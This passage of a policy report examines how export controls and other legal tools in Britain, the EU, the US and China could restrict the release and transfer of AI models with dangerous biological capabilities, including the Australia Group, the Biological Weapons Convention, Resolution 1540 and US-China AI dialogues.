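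Britain kept an amended version of an older EU regulation after it left the EU, and its ministers update the control list by secondary legislation. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists* (2025) reports that the latest changes were due to take effect on 16 December 2025, a month after the EU's. Britain can also put items on a separate national list, so it could control models without waiting for the Group. The EU regulation still applies in Northern Ireland, so a difference between the EU and British lists would create different rules for Belfast and London.

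In Switzerland, the Goods Control Act of 1996 allows the government to list items covered by international agreements or by non-binding control arrangements such as the Australia Group. If the group agreed to control biological AI models, the Swiss government could therefore list them by amending an ordinance, without a new act of parliament. Its legal basis would be weaker if it acted alone.

Passing these laws would be easier than getting developers to follow them. Large chemical and biological companies generally know the export rules, but Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, found much lower awareness among newer firms, some of which have no compliance staff. Universities have struggled with export controls for years. Some developers of biological models are start-ups and most are academics, so a doctoral student could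 break the new rule by emailing a file to a former colleague abroad. The Australia Group discussed controls on such "intangible" transfers at its June 2026 plenary, but customs officers cannot inspect them as they do physical goods. Governments would have to explain the rule to several hundred laboratories before they could fairly punish violations.

### Quantum computers and the route without consensus

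Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Other members responded by agreeing on technical thresholds among themselves and writing them into national law. Britain's controls on quantum computers took effect in April 2024. American controls followed on 6 September in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), which also covered some equipment and technology for making advanced chips.

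Gibson Dunn's *US Deploys New Playbook for Plurilateral Export Controls* (2024) argues that the American rule created tools for building such agreements as well as recognising them. The main tool is a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, or IEC. It works in three steps:

1. BIS requires a licence to export the item to any country, including allies.
2. An ally adopts a control with equivalent technical thresholds.
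3. BIS adds the ally to a table on its website, and exporters can then send the item there without a licence.

BIS was still lenient with allies that had not yet matched the control. It said it would normally approve licences for a group of friendly countries, and it gave exporters 60 days before they needed licences to send quantum items there. It would normally refuse licences for China and other countries of concern. The first countries to qualify for the exception were close Western European allies, Australia and Japan, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*.

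The EU as a whole took longer. Seven member states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, adopted their own lists, which Hogan Lovells says may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. The Commission wanted uniform controls across the Union, but it can amend Annex I only within the international commitments that member states have accepted. According to the European Commission (2025), the member states told it on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission could then treat those commitments as grounds for an update, even though the Wassenaar Arrangement itself had not agreed to control those items.

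The European Commission adopted the update to the EU's dual-use control list on 8 September 2025 and published it on 14 November, after the two-month period for objections, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The blocked items went into a new "500" series, so a quantum computer is 4A506 in the EU and 4A906 in the United States. The EU-wide control came into force more than 19 months after the British one.

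### Would this be faster for biological models?

A few willing countries could probably adopt a shared control outside the Australia Group, but the gain would be smaller than the quantum case suggests. In that case, allies left the Wassenaar process because Russia, a hostile member, was blocking it. Russia is not in the Australia Group, so an objection there would come from a friendly government, perhaps one whose laboratories the control was meant to cover. Bypassing that government would leave its developers free to export and might make it less willing to join later.

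A smaller group might save some of the nine months that the Australia Group took to adopt the DNA-synthesis software control. But most of the work would remain, including the hard parts of defining the capability, choosing a test and deciding what to do about publication.

The IEC exception would also be harder to use for biological models. BIS can easily check whether Britain's qubit threshold matches its own, but two countries could adopt the same wording about a model's capability and test for it differently. The exception also encourages allies to match American controls only if exports to them would otherwise need a licence, as exports of quantum computers did. If BIS exempted most Australia Group participants from the start, as it did for the DNA-synthesis software, American laboratories could keep working with them easily, but BIS would have little left to offer in return for matching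 controls. Allies will also value the exception only if they want the American weights, and a British company with an equally good model of its own might not need them.

A group of Britain, Canada, Switzerland, Japan, Australia and a few EU states would cover most of the leading allied producers in Epoch AI's count. It could achieve much of the extra delay of a wider agreement if the laboratories closest to matching the American model were in those countries. It would leave out some Australia Group participants, such as India and perhaps South Korea, where biotechnology start-ups are receiving public support. Israel, Singapore and China would be outside either arrangement.

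A small club might also reduce goodwill towards the Group. Brockmann reports that developing countries already have doubts about regimes that choose their own members, and that American policy under President Trump may be moving from broad non-proliferation work towards measures taken alone or with a few partners. Some governments would see a separate deal on biology as confirmation.

The sensible approach would be for BIS to circulate a text in the Australia Group while a few allies prepared national controls with the same wording. Those allies could bring their controls into force within months if the Group stalled, or replace them with the common entry if it agreed. Allies used national lists in much the same way for quantum computers, and the US rule committed the United States to keep seeking a listing in the relevant regime.

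### European rules that are not export controls

The EU can also use its AI Act to regulate foreign companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, including Chinese and American developers that European export controls don't cover. The code of practice for the most powerful of these models treats help with chemical and biological attacks as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce.

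Most biological models fall outside these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The largest genome models exceed that threshold, but they produce DNA sequences, so they would not ordinarily count. The Act also exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research. It may still cover a chatbot that helps a user operate a biological model that is not itself covered.

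In December 2025 the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would, among other things, require suppliers of certain biotechnology products, such as synthetic DNA, to check for suspicious orders. The American DNA screening policy of November 2026 takes a similar approach. The Congressional Research Service notes that it places duties on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on the developers of design models. Allies can adopt such screening rules without first agreeing on what counts as a controlled model.

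## China outside the Australia Group

Even if every member of the Australia Group controlled a biological AI model, a developer in China could still put an equivalent online. China is probably the second-largest producer of these models, but the inducements that might persuade an ally to adopt a matching control hardly apply to it. BIS might offer Britain or Japan licence-free access to American weights in return, but it could not sensibly offer this to China, because the control would exist partly to keep the weights out of China.

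China does have laws it could use to hold models back, though, and reasons of its own to fear biological misuse.

### Chinese export controls

China's *Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Biological Agents*, issued by the State Council in 2002, tied controls to a list of agents, equipment and technologies. A general Export Control Law followed in December 2020, and new regulations on dual-use items took effect four years later. CMS's *China Issues New Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2024) describes them as an effort to consolidate a fragmented system. The new regulations replaced the separate rules for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile items, according to *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Ministry of Commerce now oversees decisions about which items to control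 and who may receive them. The government published its first unified control list on 15 November 2024, according to *China's dual-use export control regulations* by Canada's Trade Commissioner Service.

The ministry can also rate the risk of each destination. Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024) lists China's non-proliferation obligations, its treaties and UN Security Council resolutions among the factors the ministry may consider. Chinese officials therefore have a legal basis for adopting a control that an international agreement calls for, but Australia Group decisions are not on that list.

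In a December 2003 white paper, the Chinese government described its biological and chemical lists as basically the same as the Group's. It is unclear how far that is still true, because the Group has since added several items that China had no duty to copy. There seems to be no recent public item-by-item comparison of the Chinese and Group lists.

China can enforce an export control when it wants to. Its licensing of rare earth exports in 2025 delayed production at car factories in several countries.

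### Whether Chinese law reaches model weights

The State Council's 2024 *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Export Control* use the term "dual-use items" broadly, to cover goods, technologies and services, "including relevant technical materials and other data". Model weights are data, so they are probably covered. The regulations apply both to transfers out of China and to supply by Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign ones. A laboratory in Beijing that gave a controlled file to a foreign organisation might therefore need a licence even if the file stayed in Beijing, much as under the American rule on deemed exports.

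But a model that fits the definition does not automatically need a licence. The ministry can require one by putting the model on its list or by imposing a temporary control, which lasts up to two years. Otherwise the exporter needs a licence only if it knows, or should know, that the item may endanger national security or contribute to weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or if the ministry has told it of such a risk. The list does not appear to include biological AI models. A company in Hangzhou could probably email private weights to an ordinary drug company in Jakarta without a licence.

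It is less clear whether posting weights online would count as an export. A public download transfers the file abroad, but no Chinese authority appears to have treated an open release as an export, and Chinese companies have released many models without any sign that they sought a licence.

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the Chinese government added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue, which gave it a say over the sale. In December 2023 it barred exports of certain cloning and gene-editing technologies for use in humans. No entry seems to name the weights of biological models, but the two additions show that China is willing to restrict both AI and biotechnology this way without waiting for other countries to agree.

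### Binding rules and guidance on pathogen design

In *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), Zhida He, Xia Hu and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory survey China's laws, official guidance and ethics rules on AI and biology. These differ considerably in what they can force a developer to do.

| Instrument | Legal force | Relevance to AI for pathogen design |
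|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law (2021) | Binding, with penalties of up to 10 million yuan | Requires risk classification of biotechnology research; does not single out AI |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (added 2025) | Binding but general | Deals with AI safety as a whole |
| AI ethics review measures (2026) | Binding on institutions | Require ethics committees and tiered review |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Puts pathogen-design applications in the "major" or "especially major" risk tier |
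| Commitments by 17 AI companies | Voluntary | Cover AI safety in general |

The most specific text on pathogen design is thus voluntary. A national standards committee wrote Framework 2.0, which also lists loss of control over knowledge about biological weapons as a risk. China Daily describes the framework as structured guidance and mentions the company commitments alongside it.

The Biosecurity Law has the strongest penalties, but it was written mainly with laboratories in mind. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high-risk or medium-risk biotechnology research, and they must get approval or register the work. If a team trained a genome model without doing any laboratory work, officials would have to decide whether the training counted as biotechnology research. The ethics rules may be more useful because a committee could question a project before the team had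 anything to release, although a university's committee may not be very strict if the university wants the publication.

Guidance can become a requirement in practice. In 2024 the same standards committee published safety tests for chatbots, and companies came to treat them as necessary for registering a service with the authorities. The registration system covers services offered to the public in China and exempts research that stays out of public use, so it is unclear how the system would apply to a model that academics post for other academics.

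The Chinese researcher Zhida He and colleagues called for the governance of model releases to keep pace with what models can do. They singled out open-weight models because it is so hard to intervene once copies have spread. Their laboratory's state backing makes their view notable, but the view is not government policy.

### The case against supplier groups

Chinese officials object to export-control groups that choose their own members and restrict what non-members can buy. In 2021 China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on the peaceful use of technology, which included a complaint about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. In a white paper on export controls published the same month as the resolution, the Chinese government condemned discriminatory restrictions and the abuse of controls for political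 ends.

The complaint has some substance. The Australia Group's members deliberate in secret and trade more easily with one another than with outsiders. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have also promised one another the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The Indonesian or Kenyan government can reasonably ask why a group it never joined should decide which models its scientists may use.

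China doesn't object to all supplier groups. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and applied that year to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members have not admitted it. It seems to object mainly to groups in which it has no say. Joining the Australia Group would give it a say, but the United States, which has concerns about possible Chinese biological weapons work, could block its membership. If China declared adherence without joining, it would be publicly following rules that other governments had written, which is the arrangement it criticises.

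Working through AI governance would meet similar resistance. In April 2026, 16 scientific societies called for an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" global system, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026). A proposal to deny models to most of the developing world would be hard to describe that way, though one that applied the same test to Chinese, American and European models would be easier.

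### What China would gain and lose

Open models have brought Chinese companies users and prestige. China Daily, reporting on an international AI safety review, credits Chinese open-weight releases with narrowing the gap with the best closed models to less than a year in some cases. Those are general-purpose models, and much less money is at stake in biological ones. University groups gain mostly citations. Controlling a handful of biological models would cost China little in sales, but officials might worry about setting a precedent for restricting general-purpose models.

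A pandemic would reach China wherever it began. CNAS warned that competition in AI and biotechnology can lead developers to put speed before safety, and considered the risk of damaging accidents especially high in China. Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist in Sydney, argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that no state benefits from the unchecked spread of open models with dangerous biological capabilities, even if some states run weapons programmes.

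That argument is strongest for misuse by small groups. A government can want to keep a capability for itself while denying it to terrorists, and limiting open release would serve both aims. A rule that also stopped the Chinese state from using its own laboratories' models would appeal far less to the Chinese government, and outsiders could not verify compliance. A realistic request to China would therefore cover what its developers publish and whom they supply.

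### Parallel rules without a treaty

China and the United States could each adopt a domestic rule without signing an agreement. A Chinese rule might require developers to test certain models before release and to get a licence before posting or exporting the weights of any model that showed a listed capability. The Commerce Ministry probably has most of the powers it would need.

Fentanyl is a useful precedent. At a summit in December 2018, Xi Jinping promised President Trump that China would control all fentanyl-type drugs as a class, and this became binding Chinese law within five months, on 1 May 2019. American officials could check the result against customs seizures, and they reported that direct shipments from China fell sharply. Chinese suppliers then sold more of the ingredients to traffickers in Mexico, who made the drug there, so the trade continued.

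An open release is easier to observe than a drug shipment. If a company in Shenzhen posts model weights for anyone to copy, foreign governments can see the page the same day, download the file and test it. Open release is the breach that would matter most for small groups, and outsiders could detect it more easily than any other. They could not detect a private sale to a foreign customer, a theft that the company kept quiet or a transfer to the Chinese army. They would also learn of an open release too late to reverse it, so the rule would depend on Chinese officials acting before publication.

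Reciprocity is the weak point of parallel American and Chinese controls. The United States has no control list entry for biological models, so a Chinese official could fairly ask what China's controls would parallel. Either government could also drop its rule whenever it felt the other was pulling ahead, without owing the other an explanation.

### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States were already discussing AI in their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using the Trump administration's term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

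On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what he expected from it. The two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either could in principle be useful for biology. A common test would help with a parallel control, and the theft of a dangerous model's weights would be worth reporting through the channel.

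Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The only specific result that American officials announced was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Bessent described it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

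Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes. Asked what minimal safeguards would involve, he said the two leaders had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian news report relaying Reuters.

None of these accounts mentions biology, and nothing else public suggests that it was on the agenda, though officials may have raised it privately. So far the dialogue has placed no obligations on developers in China, and without a published text outsiders could not tell whether anyone had broken a commitment. The dialogue is useful for biological models mainly because it gives officials who might negotiate a parallel rule a reason to meet. They could start modestly, with a promise to warn each other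 before a laboratory releases a model that has done worryingly well in a test. Even that would be delicate, because a rival government would learn from the warning where to find the capability.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

China has been a party to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1984. The treaty forbids it to develop biological weapons and obliges it to prevent such work on its territory. These duties bind the Chinese state, so they apply to developers in China only through Chinese law, and China decides what that law contains.

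The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could agree at a review conference, the next of which is due by 2027, that the duty of prevention extends to AI models. This would give China a reason to act that did not come from the Australia Group, and China would have helped to write the agreement. But review conferences decide by consensus, and a text that satisfied every party would probably be too general for a company to work out which model weights it could post.

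Checking compliance would be harder still. Goldsmith notes that the convention has no verification provisions. Its parties spent years drafting an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, though it is not clear how that would work. Traditional inspections, designed for physical equipment such as fermenters, would be a poor fit anyway because inspectors have no means of counting copies of a file. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where China has a veto.

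### Security Council Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004, requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors and to maintain effective controls, including export controls, on "related materials". China voted for the resolution and is bound by it whether or not China belongs to any supplier group.

The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists". If the Australia Group listed a type of genome model, other governments could argue that the Group is a relevant arrangement, that the weights of such models are therefore related materials, and that China must control their export. China could answer that an arrangement it never joined is not relevant to it. The resolution does not name the arrangements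 it means, so neither side could prove its case from the text.

Even a weak legal argument might help officials in Beijing who already favoured a control. They could present the control as carrying out a Security Council decision, which is one of the considerations that Chinese export regulations recognise, rather than as giving in to Washington. The resolution also focuses on non-state actors, the part of the problem where Chinese and American interests are closest.

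If China accepted the argument, its developers would need a licence to export the listed weights, though China would decide how strictly to apply the rule. A Security Council committee collects national reports and records which laws each state has passed. It does not inspect companies and cannot punish a state that does not comply. Outsiders could therefore learn that China had a rule for biological models, but not whether a particular laboratory had obeyed it.

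### Agreements among scientists

Scientists in the United States and China have gone further than their governments. In April 2026 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that includes leading Chinese and Western researchers, met in London. Participants included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full statement, whose signatories gave the two countries particular responsibility for coordination.

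They recommended that only vetted users have access to high-consequence biological capabilities until broader defences mature. They also wanted authorities to get early access to potentially dangerous systems, under tiers of oversight modelled on those for laboratories. For open-weight models, they asked developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, which they thought could slow its spread but would not be a lasting solution by itself. They did not ask for export controls.

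Unofficial talks in Beijing in November 2025 produced another statement, according to NTI, an American non-profit. The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, which NTI signed with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), calls for technical guardrails on AI tools for biology and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and customers. CACDA is close to the Chinese government's arms-control officials, so its signature suggests that Beijing does not object strongly to these ideas.

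Neither statement obliges any developer in China to act. A signatory could apply the recommendations in his own institute, but outsiders would mostly be unable to verify that he had. Data filtering is a partial exception, because a qualified evaluator could download an open model and test whether it was weak in the areas the developer claimed to have removed. Outsiders could also check DNA screening fairly easily by placing harmless trial orders, if the Chinese authorities allowed them.

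These meetings may be more useful for giving officials something to copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that several participants at a Washington roundtable thought expert talks could still improve safety while formal diplomacy moved slowly. Scientists can work out what a shared test should measure without first settling who may join the Australia Group, and a Chinese ministry could adopt the result as its own standard.
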